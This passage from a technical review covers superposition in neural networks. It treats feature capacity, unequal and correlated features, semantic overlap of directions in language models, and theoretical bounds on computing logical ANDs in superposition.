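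The papers also differ on how the loss depends on the number of active features, $k$. Liu and colleagues found it roughly proportional to $k$ for a given degree of superposition, whereas Guo and colleagues found it nearly quadratic in $k$ once the network stores every feature. The difference may depend on whether most of the error falls on inactive or active features. Each active feature disturbs the readings of all the inactive ones, which gives a total error proportional to $k$. The $k$ active readings each receive noise from the other active features, which gives a total proportional to $k^2$. The error on active features dominates only if the bias removes most of the error on inactive ones. Liu and colleagues' test had 1,000 unequally frequent features and at most about seven active on average, too few for cross-talk to behave like normally distributed noise.

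### Where the approximation is weakest

Guo and colleagues found that when the network stores all the features, most of the error in their predicted loss comes from assuming that cross-talk is normally distributed. They trained a version of the network in which all directions had to have the same length, and measured the cosines between them. The variance was already at the Welch floor, so training could reduce the loss further only by changing the shape of the noise distribution.

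It did so by making large positive cross-talk rarer than under a normal distribution. Only positive cross-talk gets past the bias and the ReLU, so less of it reaches the outputs of inactive features, and the normal approximation slightly overestimates the loss. When Guo and colleagues used the measured distribution instead, the prediction matched. The discrepancy shrinks as $d/n$ falls, so it should matter little for a layer with hundreds of features per dimension.

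The assumptions about the data are harder to correct for. The derivation of $k \ln(n/k)$ assumes that features fire independently and equally often, and neither is likely to be true of features of text.

The transition may also depend on the loss function. Under squared error, dropping a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, and keeping a short direction for it does not reduce that amount. Language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct next token. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may favour keeping a nonzero direction even for an unimportant token, because a direction with negative overlaps with the others reduces the interference from that token. If so, a language model might have no clear split between stored and dropped tokens, even at widths where the toy model has one. Guo and colleagues tested only squared error, and leave open whether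 the transition occurs under other losses and in other architectures.

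## Unequal and co-occurring features

The critical width $k \ln(n/k)$ assumes equal, independent features. In text, a feature for commas fires far more often than one for a particular treaty, and the network has to divide its dimensions unevenly among such unequal features. Features also fire together, as when a feature for dogs fires on every text about golden retrievers, and the interference between them then stops behaving like random noise.

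### What share of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes $j = i$, so capacity lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 0 by convention when the network has dropped the feature. In the pentagon, the squared cosines between one direction and all five, including itself, add up to 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 2/5. Elhage and colleagues used an equivalent formula to measure the dimensions per feature in their toy model.

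Capacity also measures how well a feature can be read. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $C_i$ is the squared correlation between the value of feature $i$ and the value read out by a dot product.

The capacities of all the features add up to at most $d$. The proof has three steps:

1. Write the dot products $w_i \cdot w_j$ in an $n \times n$ table and divide each row by its length. Each row is then a vector of length 1 in $n$-dimensional space, and the square of its $i$-th entry is $C_i$.
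2. The table has rank at most $d$, so all the rows lie in a subspace of at most $d$ dimensions. The $i$-th entry of a unit vector in that subspace cannot be larger than the length of the $i$-th coordinate axis's projection onto the subspace.
3. The squared lengths of these $n$ projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most $d$.

This rule limits the features' total capacity but not the number of features. With one million random directions at width 4,096, each feature has a capacity of about 0.0041, and the total is about 4,079, nearly all of the 4,096 available. The typical-case estimate for the same layer still allowed about 37 features to be active at once, so a feature can be readable with less than half a percent of a dimension if it is rare enough.

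The definition assumes that each feature is read along its own direction, which understates what a better readout can do. The cat and happy directions have a cosine of 0.6, so each feature has a capacity of 0.74, for a total of 1.47 out of 2. But reading each feature with a vector at right angles to the other's direction recovers both values exactly. Scherlis and colleagues give an alternative definition, $w_i^T (WW^T)^{-1} w_i$, where $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. It gives both features a capacity of 1, and its total is $d$ whenever the directions span the space. They suspected, without checking, that it corresponds to the best linear readout. This is correct for uncorrelated features of equal variance, because the expression then equals the share of a feature's variance that a linear regression on the activations explains.

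### Who gets a full dimension, a share or nothing

Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing $d$ dimensions of capacity among features to minimize the loss. Suppose that any division is possible and that more capacity for a feature never raises the loss. Call the reduction in loss per unit of added capacity a feature's marginal benefit. At the best division, all features with a partial share have the same marginal benefit, because otherwise moving a little capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this shared value when it already has one, and gets nothing if its marginal benefit is below this value even at zero capacity.

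Capacity must also have diminishing returns for the best division to give features a fraction of a dimension each. If each additional amount of capacity is worth more than the last, the best division gives some features a full dimension and the rest none.

To see when returns diminish, they solved a small network exactly. Its inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and its task is to compute a weighted sum of their squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$. The weight $v_i$ is the feature's importance. The network compresses the inputs into $d$ numbers, squares each, and adds them up together with a constant. Its expected loss is

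$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the average fourth power of an input, its fourth moment. The formula resembles the loss of the linear network in the previous section, with one term for storing features well and another for interference. The fourth moment sets the balance between them.

At $\kappa = 3$, the value for a normal distribution, both terms have weight 2, so the loss is twice the squared distance between the table of dot products and a table with the importances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table of rank $d$ that minimizes this distance keeps the $d$ largest importances and drops the rest. Below 3, interference adds more to the loss, and the network still stores at most $d$ features. Above 3, the network can lower the loss by accepting some interference to store more features.

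Rare features have large fourth moments. Take a feature that is zero except with probability $p$, when it is $+1/\sqrt{p}$ or $-1/\sqrt{p}$ with equal chance. Its variance is 1 and its fourth moment is $p \times 1/p^2 = 1/p$, which exceeds 3 when the feature fires on fewer than a third of inputs. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, after subtracting the mean and scaling the variance to 1, the fourth moment is

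$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

This exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 21% or above 79%. At $p = 0.005$ it is 198.

The table applies their solution to six features in three dimensions. All six are the $\pm$ kind. Five have importance 1, and the importance of the sixth varies.

| Firing rate | Fourth moment | Sixth feature dropped if its importance is below | Sixth feature gets its own dimension if above |
|---|---|---|---|
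| 33% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 0.017 | 2.5 |

As features become rarer, they share dimensions over a wider range of importance, with most of the widening at the bottom. For a layer of width 4,096 with one million features, 37 of them active on average, the same formulas give limits of about 0.018 and 240 times the importance of the other features. A feature would need to reach the upper limit to get a dimension to itself.

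The threshold of 3 applies only to this model. In the opposite pair of 0-or-1 features read with a ReLU, sharing one dimension had a lower loss than dropping a feature for $p$ up to $1/3$, where the fourth moment is only 1.5. Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with ReLU and GELU activations on their own task and found the same pattern as with squares, in which common features jumped suddenly from no capacity to a full dimension and rare ones changed gradually. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, however, features stayed at a capacity near one half over a large region. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

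A short calculation shows why. Put two on-or-off features on opposite directions, with importance 1 and $I$, where $I$ is at most 1. Both are lost when they fire together, which costs $p^2(1 + I)$. Dropping the less important one and guessing its average costs $I\,p(1-p)$. Sharing is better when

$$I > \frac{p}{1 - 2p}$$

At a firing rate of 0.5%, a feature will share its dimension with one about 200 times less important, because the two so rarely fire together.

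The two models also differ in their geometry. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any arrangement with total capacity $d$ splits into blocks of features, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others. The capacities within a block add up to the dimension of its subspace. Small blocks produce the fixed capacities of the toy model, such as 2/3 each for three equal features in a plane. The solved network has one large block, in which capacities can take any value.

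### Frequent and rare features

A feature's firing rate affects its storage much as its importance does, since dropping a feature that fires twice as often adds about twice as much to the average loss. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of equal features, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed the firing rate of one. The other four moved away from it when it fired more often and closer to it when it fired less often. Below a certain rate, the network abruptly dropped the rare feature and stored the other four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

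Guo and colleagues tested unequal firing rates with 10,000 features, of which 10 were active on average per input. They made the firing rate of the $i$-th most frequent feature proportional to $i^{-a}$. At $a = 0.2$, the most frequent feature fires on about 0.5% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.08%. Narrow networks mainly stored the frequent features. As $a$ increased, the loss fell, but the width needed to store every feature rose because the rarest features are the last ones worth storing.

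The loss is lower partly because the dropped features matter less. At $a = 0.7$, the rarer half of the features accounts for only 20% of all firings, against 50% when rates are equal. But the loss also fell in networks wide enough to store every feature. The paper's simple approximation, in which all stored features receive the same noise, predicts no such fall in the limit of wide networks with many more features than dimensions.

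Frequent features got more room in the networks. Guo and colleagues measured a feature's room with the alternative definition of capacity, applied to directions scaled to length 1, and found that the noise on a feature is roughly inversely proportional to its room. With less noise to filter out, frequent features also had shorter vectors and biases closer to zero. An extension of their theory to slightly unequal rates predicts the direction of all these changes but overestimates their size. The overestimate is not surprising, since the rates are far from equal even at $a = 0.2$, where the most frequent feature fires five times as often as the average one.

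The split into stored and dropped features held only up to an exponent $a$ of about 1. At $a = 2$, tested with one feature active on average, the lengths of the feature vectors declined smoothly with rank, so any count of stored features depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Word frequencies in text fall roughly as one over rank, at the edge of this range. The exponent for features inside a language model is unknown. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 0.5 for a synthetic dataset meant to imitate such features, with activation rates from 40% down to 0.05%.

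### Two features that fire together or never do

The readout of the opposite pair fails only when both features fire, which has probability $p^2$ if they are independent. If $q$ is the actual probability that both fire, the expected squared error of the pair is $2q$. Guo and colleagues give the version for features with varying values, in which $q$ multiplies the average error of a collision. Dropping one feature and guessing its average still costs $p(1-p)$, so sharing is better when

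$$q < \tfrac12\, p(1-p)$$

The table takes two on-or-off features that each fire on 1% of inputs. Dropping one of them costs 0.0099.

| How often the second fires when the first does | $q$ | Error from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Always | 0.01 | 0.020 |

A positive correlation between two features can raise the error a hundredfold, even if each feature stays equally rare. Sharing a dimension no longer helps when about half of their firings coincide. Activation sparsity, measured by $k$, therefore doesn't determine whether two features can share a dimension.

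A negative correlation has the opposite effect. Two independent features that each fire on 40% of inputs are too common to share a dimension, because sharing gives an error of 0.32 and dropping one feature gives only 0.24. If the two features never fire together, they can share a dimension with no error. Language has many mutually exclusive features, such as a text being mainly in French or mainly in Japanese.

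### Groups that fire together

In a layer with many features, correlated firing adds a second sum to the variance of the cross-talk. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between features $i$ and $j$, the variance on feature $i$ is

$$\sum_j c_{ij}^2\,\text{Var}(x_j) \;+\; \sum_{j \ne l} c_{ij}\,c_{il}\,\text{Cov}(x_j, x_l)$$

Here $j$ and $l$ run over the features other than $i$. The earlier noise estimate of $k/d$ includes only the first sum, because the covariances are zero when features fire independently.

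Suppose a group of $m$ on-or-off features all have the same cosine $c$ with feature $i$, and every two of them have correlation ρ. Their contribution to the variance is

$$p(1-p)\,c^2\, m\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The standard deviation grows with $\sqrt{m}$ at ρ = 0, as in the typical case, and with $m$ at ρ = 1, as in the worst case. This is why the eight best-aligned features in the earlier example often caused errors once they shared a topic.

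The growth depends on the signs of the cosines. If half of the group has cosine $c$ with feature $i$ and the other half has $-c$, the contributions cancel exactly whenever the whole group fires. For random directions, positive and negative covariance terms are equally likely, so the average variance stays at $k/d$. But some features have poor cancellation and receive the same error every time the group fires. Training can arrange the directions so that contributions cancel well for the features where interference matters most.

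Correlation also changes how many features are active at once. Guo and colleagues drew the number of active features from increasingly wide distributions with the same mean, then chose at random which features fired. With 10,000 features and a mean of 20 active, they raised the variance of that number to as much as 200, ten times its value under independence. The critical width rose, and in networks that stored every feature, the loss rose roughly in proportion to the variance.

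A variance of 200 requires a correlation of only about 0.0009 between any two features, because 10,000 features form 50 million pairs. Correlations too weak to notice in any single pair can therefore have a large effect on the layer. But the features in these experiments were interchangeable, with no topics or groups, so the experiments don't test whether a network can benefit from how it arranges related features.

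### When overlap helps

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of correlated or anticorrelated features. The features in a correlated set were all active or all inactive together, although their values varied independently. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be active at a time. The networks placed correlated features at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less, and on a single shared direction if there was even less. Anticorrelated features tended to end up opposite each other.

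A network that had to fit two correlated sets of three features into three dimensions usually arranged them as an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. Features in the same set were at right angles, so they did not interfere with each other, and errors occurred only when both sets were active. In a larger network with two sets, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal even though the layer as a whole was in superposition.

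Suppose a network has one dimension for two features that always fire together, with independent values between 0 and 1. On inputs where they are active, placing them in opposite directions gives an average squared error of 1/3, the same as storing one and ignoring the other. If both share one direction with length $1/\sqrt2$, each reading is the average of the two values, and the error is only 1/12. The network then keeps the sum of the two values but loses their difference, as principal component analysis would.

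Six features in three correlated pairs, stored in two dimensions, formed a hexagon with partners next to each other when the pairs were rare. As the pairs became more frequent, partners merged.

Overlap between co-occurring features can also correct readout errors. In the pentagon, the readout was exact when two neighbours fired together, because their positive overlap cancelled the bias. When two features two places apart fired together, the readout gave a third feature instead. Making features that often fire together neighbours would therefore improve the readout.

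The same effect helps in wide layers. At width 4,096 with one million features, 100 random active features gave about 690 false positives at a threshold of ½. Suppose instead that the 100 form 20 groups of five, where members of a group usually fire together and their directions have pairwise cosines of 0.1. When a whole group fires, each member's readout is 1.4, so the threshold can rise to 0.7. The standard deviation of the cross-talk on other features also rises, from 0.156 to 0.185, but this is a smaller proportional increase. The expected number of false positives drops to about 80.

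For a group of $m$ features with mutual cosine $c$, the reading grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)c$, while the noise grows by only the square root of that factor.

The gain comes with more errors on unusual inputs. When four of the five features fire, the readout for the fifth is 0.4, and noise pushes it over the threshold about 5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for unrelated directions. The geometry suits inputs where the whole group fires, so the readout sometimes reports a missing member as active.

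### Related features in language models

Related concepts overlap in language models. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in the residual streams of two Llama models with widths of 3,072 and 8,192. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted the model's average activations for one word from those for its opposite, and averaged the ten differences. They compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words on the same scales.

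The projections of the 360 words onto each direction correlated with the human ratings, with correlations above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst. The cosines between the 32 directions also correlated with the correlations between the scales in the survey. For instance, if people rated beautiful things as soft, the directions for beauty and softness tended to have a positive cosine.

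Three principal components explained more than 45% of the variance of the directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If all 32 directions were orthogonal, three components would explain 9%. If the directions have equal lengths, the typical cosine between them must be at least 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger to produce shares this large. Random directions would have typical cosines of 0.018 and 0.011, so the noise model underestimates the overlap between these related directions by a factor of at least ten.

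These overlaps affect what the models do. Kozlowski and Boutyline added one scale's direction to the residual stream at the tokens of a word, scaled to a third of the length of the stream's vector, and asked the model to place the word on the other scales. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful, for example, should make the model more likely to call it soft. The size and direction of these side effects followed the cosines between the scales. The side effects were smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the effects on the targeted scale.

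None of this shows that the overlap is useful to the models, or that training selected for it. The survey correlations and steering results would look the same if the 32 directions were mixtures of orthogonal features. Suppose a model stores "good", "attractive" and "gentle" as orthogonal directions of equal length. A direction for beautiful–ugly might then be good plus attractive, and one for kind–cruel might be good plus gentle. The cosine between these two directions is ½, even though the underlying features don't overlap. Averaging over antonyms and whole prompts makes such mixtures likely. Telling the two explanations apart would require starting from the model's own features, whereas the experiment starts from human scales.

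### Counting aligned features

The number of features a layer stores depends on whether "beautiful" and "kind" are treated as two features, or as three with "good" included. The directions for "beautiful" and "kind" have cosine ½, so a packing count with a tolerance of 0.1 would include at most one of them. A count of human concepts would include both, even though the activations are the same.

A practical test of whether two features are separate is how reliably a readout identifies which one fired when only one did. Let their directions have cosine $c$, and let cross-talk from other features have standard deviation σ along any direction. The best linear comparison separates the two cases by a margin of $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. For 37 other active features at width 4,096, σ is 0.095. The comparison then picks the wrong feature about 1% of the time at $c = 0.9$ and about 23% of the time at $c =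 0.99$. By this test, two features with a cosine of 0.9 are separate, although almost any packing tolerance would rule them out.

The link between the sum rule for capacity and readable variance holds only for uncorrelated features. If two features always have the same value, both can be read perfectly from one direction, so a single dimension explains the variance of both. For correlated features of equal variance, the most variance that $d$ dimensions can explain linearly is the sum of the $d$ largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.

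Suppose one million features form groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups. Each group's largest eigenvalue is 5.5. A layer of width 4,096 can then explain about 22,500 features' worth of variance, against 4,096 if the features were uncorrelated. But it stores only one average for each of 4,096 groups, so its activations don't show which members of a group are active.

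The number of features a network can store also depends on which errors the loss penalises. For example, 100 feature directions can be spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions. If one feature is active with value 1, its own reading is 1 and all the others are lower, even without a ReLU, so a loss that measures only the active feature's error would be zero. If the loss sums squared error over every output, the other 99 readings would add up to a loss of 49, while outputting zero everywhere would give a loss of 1. Neighbouring directions also have a cosine of 0.998, so even slight noise would often make the wrong feature's reading the highest.

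Counting aligned features separately is reasonable only if they sometimes fire separately, the noise is low enough to tell them apart when they do, and the network's task depends on the difference. Hierarchies are a common borderline case. In the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, some features can fire only when a parent feature does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". If dog fires on 1% of inputs and golden retriever on 0.1%, their correlation is about 0.31. A network could store one direction for each feature, or one for dog and one for the difference between a golden retriever and dogs in general. Both schemes use two directions and carry the same information, but in the second, the activations represent a golden retriever as the sum of the two directions, which overlaps strongly with the dog direction.

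## Limits on computing with stored features

A stored feature is useful only if a later layer can read it and combine it with others. Suppose a layer stores two on-or-off features, "this text is in French" and "this text is a question", and a later layer needs the feature "this text is a French question". The new feature is the AND of the two stored ones, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. With exact feature values, one neuron can compute it:

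$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Interference makes the readings inexact, and detecting that two features are both active requires more accurate readings than detecting one. If each reading is within ε of its true value of 0 or 1, the readings of two active features sum to at least 2 − 2ε, and those of one active and one inactive feature sum to at most 1 + 2ε. A threshold on the sum separates these cases only if ε is below ¼, whereas detecting a single feature requires only that ε be below ½.

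Readings that fall on the correct side of ½ may still be too inaccurate to compute with. If inactive features read as high as 0.49 and active ones anywhere from 0.51 to 1.5, one active and one inactive feature can add up to 1.99, while two active ones can add up to only 1.02, so a larger sum doesn't mean that both features are active. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, therefore require every reading to be within ε of the true value on every input. They prove that features without such a margin may not combine at all, even after another layer of neurons.

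The number of possible ANDs also grows quickly. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one neuron per pair would need that many neurons.

### Sharing neurons between ANDs

Hänni and colleagues compute all the pairs with far fewer neurons when few features are active. First take the case where each input feature has its own coordinate:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1. Its output is zero unless at least two of its features are active.
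2. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 4,096 neurons and each connects to any given feature with probability 1/8. Two features then share about 64 neurons. If only those two features are active, all 64 neurons output 1, so their average output is 1. If one of them is active together with a third feature, only about 8 of the 64 also connect to the third feature and output 1, so the average over the 64 is about 0.125.

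A union bound, like the one for random directions, shows that random connections have more than an 80% chance of putting all 499,500 readings, one for each pair of features, on the correct side of ½ for every input with at most two active features. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of input features.

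This count leaves out the weights needed to read the results. Each AND has its own readout vector with about 64 nonzero weights, so the readouts need about 32 million nonzero weights, compared with about 512,000 in the layer. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which uses the same task for a toy model, points out that the readout makes the network effectively two layers deep.

An AND can be readable even from a layer that was not trained to compute it. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias. The readout for a pair of features adds the outputs of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. With standard normal weights and both features active, the first group outputs 0.80 per neuron on average and the second 0.33, because weights of opposite sign partly cancel. With one feature active, both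 groups average 0.40, so the difference is zero.

Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is weak evidence that a model uses a feature, and that the same caution applies to features from sparse autoencoders. A network can therefore have many more readable properties than features that it computes for later use.

### Counting parameter settings

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how many chosen outputs a network can compute if it must also write them back into $d$ dimensions for the next step. In their version of the task, the network receives $m$ on-or-off features and must compute $n$ specified ANDs in a specified order. They prove that the network needs at least $\sqrt{n \log n}$ neurons and $n \log n$ parameters, up to constant factors.

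The proof counts how many different tasks one network design has to handle:

1. Choose $n$ pairs of features. Their ANDs can appear at the output in $n!$ different orders, and each order is a different function.
2. A general-purpose design must be able to compute all $n!$ functions, with only its parameters changing. Two different functions cannot have the same parameters, because the same parameters always give the same outputs.
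3. Parameters that take up $B$ bits have at most $2^B$ settings, so $B$ must be at least $\log_2(n!)$, which is about $n \log_2 n - 1.44n$.
4. A fixed number of $d \times d$ weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds a number of bits proportional to $d^2$. So $d^2$ must be at least of order $n \log n$.

Three outputs have six possible orders, so specifying one order takes three bits. For one million outputs, it takes about 18.5 million bits. A network of width $d$ can therefore compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ such features.

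At $d = 4{,}096$, $d^2/\ln d$ is about 2.0 million, omitting constants. The constants matter, since the ceiling for a single weight matrix is 0.9 million at one bit per weight and 6.3 million at eight.

Storing the same outputs can take a width of only order $\log n$ when the number of active features is fixed. The table uses natural logarithms and omits all constants.

| Outputs | Width to store them, $\log n$ | Width to compute them, $\sqrt{n \log n}$ |
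|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 300 |
| 1 million | 14 | 3,700 |
| 100 million | 18 | 43,000 |

The limit holds for any activation function and any connections between neurons, so a better nonlinearity would not raise it. The argument requires only inputs with two active features, one input for each chosen pair, so greater sparsity would not help either.

Allowing errors changes the bound little. If the network may be wrong on up to 10% of these inputs, Adler and Shavit count only orders that differ on more than 20% of the inputs, because no single network can compute two such orders within the allowed error. At least $(0.8n)!$ orders remain, and one million outputs still require about 14.5 million bits.

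The order of the outputs matters much more. If the network may produce its ANDs in any order, the counting argument depends only on which pairs are chosen. Choosing one million of the 50 million pairs that 10,000 features form takes at least 5.6 million bits. Computing every pair involves no choice, so the argument gives no limit. The shared-neuron layer above avoids the limit this way, because only the readouts pick out particular ANDs. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their limits may overstate the constraint on tasks where order doesn't matter.

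### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any list of $n$ ANDs with about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ neurons and a constant number of layers. The neuron count is only about $\sqrt{\log n}$ times their lower bound. The network's outputs are exact when at most two input features are active.

The idea is easiest to see when each feature appears in only one AND:

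1. Each feature has a codeword, a small random set of neurons, and an active feature adds 1 to each neuron in its codeword. The activations are the sum of the active features' codewords.
2. Each AND also has a random codeword, called its output channel. The weights read an input feature by averaging over its codeword, and write the result onto the channel of the AND that uses it. "French" and "question" therefore arrive at the same neurons.
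3. With a bias of −1, a channel neuron receives 1 if both features are active and 0 or less otherwise. The ReLU keeps only the 1.
4. The next layer averages over each channel and writes the result onto a new codeword for the output. Further biases and ReLUs turn small errors into 0 and values near 1 into exactly 1.

The network does not need a separate neuron for each feature value. Reading a million features from 4,096 neurons and writing them onto 4,096 others can be described with two very large matrices, but the network uses only their product, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

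The network must be wide enough for the cleaning step to remove the interference between features. Each neuron belongs to many codewords and picks up a little interference from each. For the simpler task of only rearranging the features, Adler and Shavit bound this interference at order $n\log^2 n/d^2$ per neuron, where $d$ is the width. Once $d$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{n}\log n$, the interference stays below ¼ and the cleaning step removes it completely.

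A feature that appears in many ANDs would otherwise add activity to many channels at once, so the construction handles it differently. With one million outputs, any feature used in more than about 32 of them gets a reusable random code, similar to the random connections in Hänni and colleagues' layer.

The construction scales poorly with the number of active features. Allowing $k$ of them multiplies the resources it needs by a factor of order $k\,2^k \log m$. For $k = 10$, $k\,2^k$ is 10,240, so the construction is not useful for layers with dozens of active features. The upper limit of $d^2/\log d$ still applies to those layers.

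### How errors grow from layer to layer

Networks usually compute several ANDs in sequence, and small errors can double at each step. Suppose active features have readout values of 1.01 and inactive ones 0.01. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ then outputs 0.02 instead of 0 when only one feature is active. If the next layer combines this result with an active feature whose error is also 0.02, the output is 0.04. If the error keeps doubling, it reaches 0.64 after six layers, and a threshold at ½ would wrongly classify the feature as active.

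A nonlinear step can stop this growth by returning each reading to 0 or 1:

$$\text{ReLU}(2x - \tfrac12) - \text{ReLU}(2x - \tfrac32)$$

This equals 0 when $x$ is at most ¼ and 1 when $x$ is at least ¾. An error of 0.2 becomes zero, and any later error has to build up from zero again. But the formula uses two neurons per feature, so a layer with more features than neurons has to correct errors while the features remain in superposition.

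Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers, which take on-or-off features in superposition and return the same features with less interference. A network of width $d$ built this way can imitate a circuit with about $d^{3/2}$ logic gates in each layer, up to logarithmic factors. The circuit can have any depth up to a polynomial in its width, and the network needs two layers for each circuit layer. The result holds on all but a negligible fraction of inputs for which at most $k$ values are active at every stage.

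There is weak evidence of similar correction in a real model. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in which small changes to the activations barely changed the output.

### Why the two capacities differ

The exponent 3/2 comes from comparing the errors an AND layer leaves with the errors a correction layer can tolerate. The current version of *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives the calculation for a fixed number of active features. An AND layer leaves errors of order $1/\sqrt d$ in the readings, and a correction layer works only if the incoming errors are below about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. This limit falls as the number of features $n$ grows, and it reaches $1/\sqrt d$ when $n$ is about $d^{3/2}$.

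At width 4,096, with constants and logarithms omitted, the AND layer's error is 1/64, or 0.016. The correction layer tolerates 0.025 with 100,000 features but only 0.008 with one million. The two are equal at

$$n = d^{3/2} = 262{,}144$$

Beyond this number, the guarantee for the correction layer no longer covers the errors that the AND layer produces.

Changing the readout vectors cannot reduce the AND layer's errors much. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves that, with many more features than dimensions, the Welch floor of about $1/\sqrt d$ on typical cross-talk applies to any linear readout with a response of 1 to its own feature.

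Adler and Shavit's networks can tolerate less accurate linear readings because their cleaning step recovers exact values as long as the noise stays below a constant such as ¼. The noise in their construction reaches that constant only when $n$ is of order $d^2/\log^2 d$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* therefore treats the two results as compatible, and stresses that $d^{3/2}$ limits one method's guarantee and does not rule out other designs.

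For large enough widths, $d^2/\log^2 d$ is far above $d^{3/2}$, but at a width of 4,096 it is about 242,000, slightly below the $d^{3/2}$ value of 262,144. Both formulas omit constants, so they don't determine which method would compute more features at that width.

Both guarantees weaken sharply as more features become active. Hänni and colleagues' required width grows as $n^{2/3}k^2$, so at a fixed width the number of features falls as $1/k^3$. With ten active features, the formula gives only 262 features at width 4,096, fewer than the number of dimensions. Neither construction therefore guarantees computation in superposition for a layer of this width with dozens of active features. The counting limit still allows up to order $d^2/\log d$ outputs, so this shows only that these two methods are inefficient there.

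### What the theorems cover

Both results concern on-or-off features and logical tasks. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Features in real networks may have continuous values, and Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear whether a significant fraction of them are sparse.

Shi and colleagues note that the lower bound on width assumes a fixed depth. A deeper network has more parameters, so the same counting argument allows roughly $L$ times as many outputs in total for a network with $L$ layers.

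The counting argument also bounds what almost all functions in a family require, but individual functions can be much simpler. The ANDs that matter in language may follow regular patterns that take fewer bits to describe than an arbitrary list. Adler and Shavit suggest applying the count to language models by training one architecture on many shuffled copies of the same text. If each shuffle produced a sufficiently different function, the parameters would need enough bits to distinguish them. Adler and Shavit don't prove that the functions would differ enough.

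### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the best-known trained example, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is a network with 50 neurons, trained to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 rarely active inputs. A simple solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. A network that does better might be computing in superposition or exploiting something else in the task.

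*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* summarises two later papers on this question, both from 2026. Bhagat and colleagues argued that the standard network, trained on squared error, mostly exploits a mixing term in the task and does little real computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the fourth power of the error and found that the network gave each feature a sparse codeword over the neurons, which they interpreted as computation in superposition.

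The choice of loss plausibly matters because it determines how heavily training penalizes ignoring a feature compared with reading every feature a little inaccurately. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds 100 times as much as those 100 errors combined.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* trained five networks with squared-error loss and five with fourth-power loss, on inputs that were each active 1% of the time, and tested them with inputs that were either on or off. In the squared-error networks, the ReLU changed only 4.6% of the values it received, so the networks were almost linear. Their decisions about which features were active matched those of a linear readout on 99.1% of inputs, and they were right only 49% of the time when one feature was active. In the fourth-power networks, the ReLU changed 48.6% of the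 values, and the decisions matched those of a linear readout on only 21.8% of inputs. These networks correctly identified every tested set of three active features.

These results fit the view that only the second kind of network computes in superposition. The fourth-power networks identified active features better, but their squared error on the training task, the original measure, was higher (0.0012 against 0.0008).

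It is also unclear how much the network's own nonlinear computation contributes. With four active features, a thresholded linear readout of the same fourth-power networks was correct in 98.5% of trials, compared with 84.4% for the networks themselves. With five, the readout's accuracy fell to 29% and the networks' to 75%.

In a larger experiment with widths up to 400, the networks had a growing lead over fitted linear readouts with thresholds. But the network's own output layer is such a readout, so a fitted one could in principle have done equally well. The lead shows that the fitting procedure missed a good readout, and it gives no evidence that the network can do something a linear readout cannot. The first version of the paper also reported that a readout taken before the ReLU beat the network by a full active feature. The current version corrects an error in how thresholds were chosen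 and withdraws that claim.

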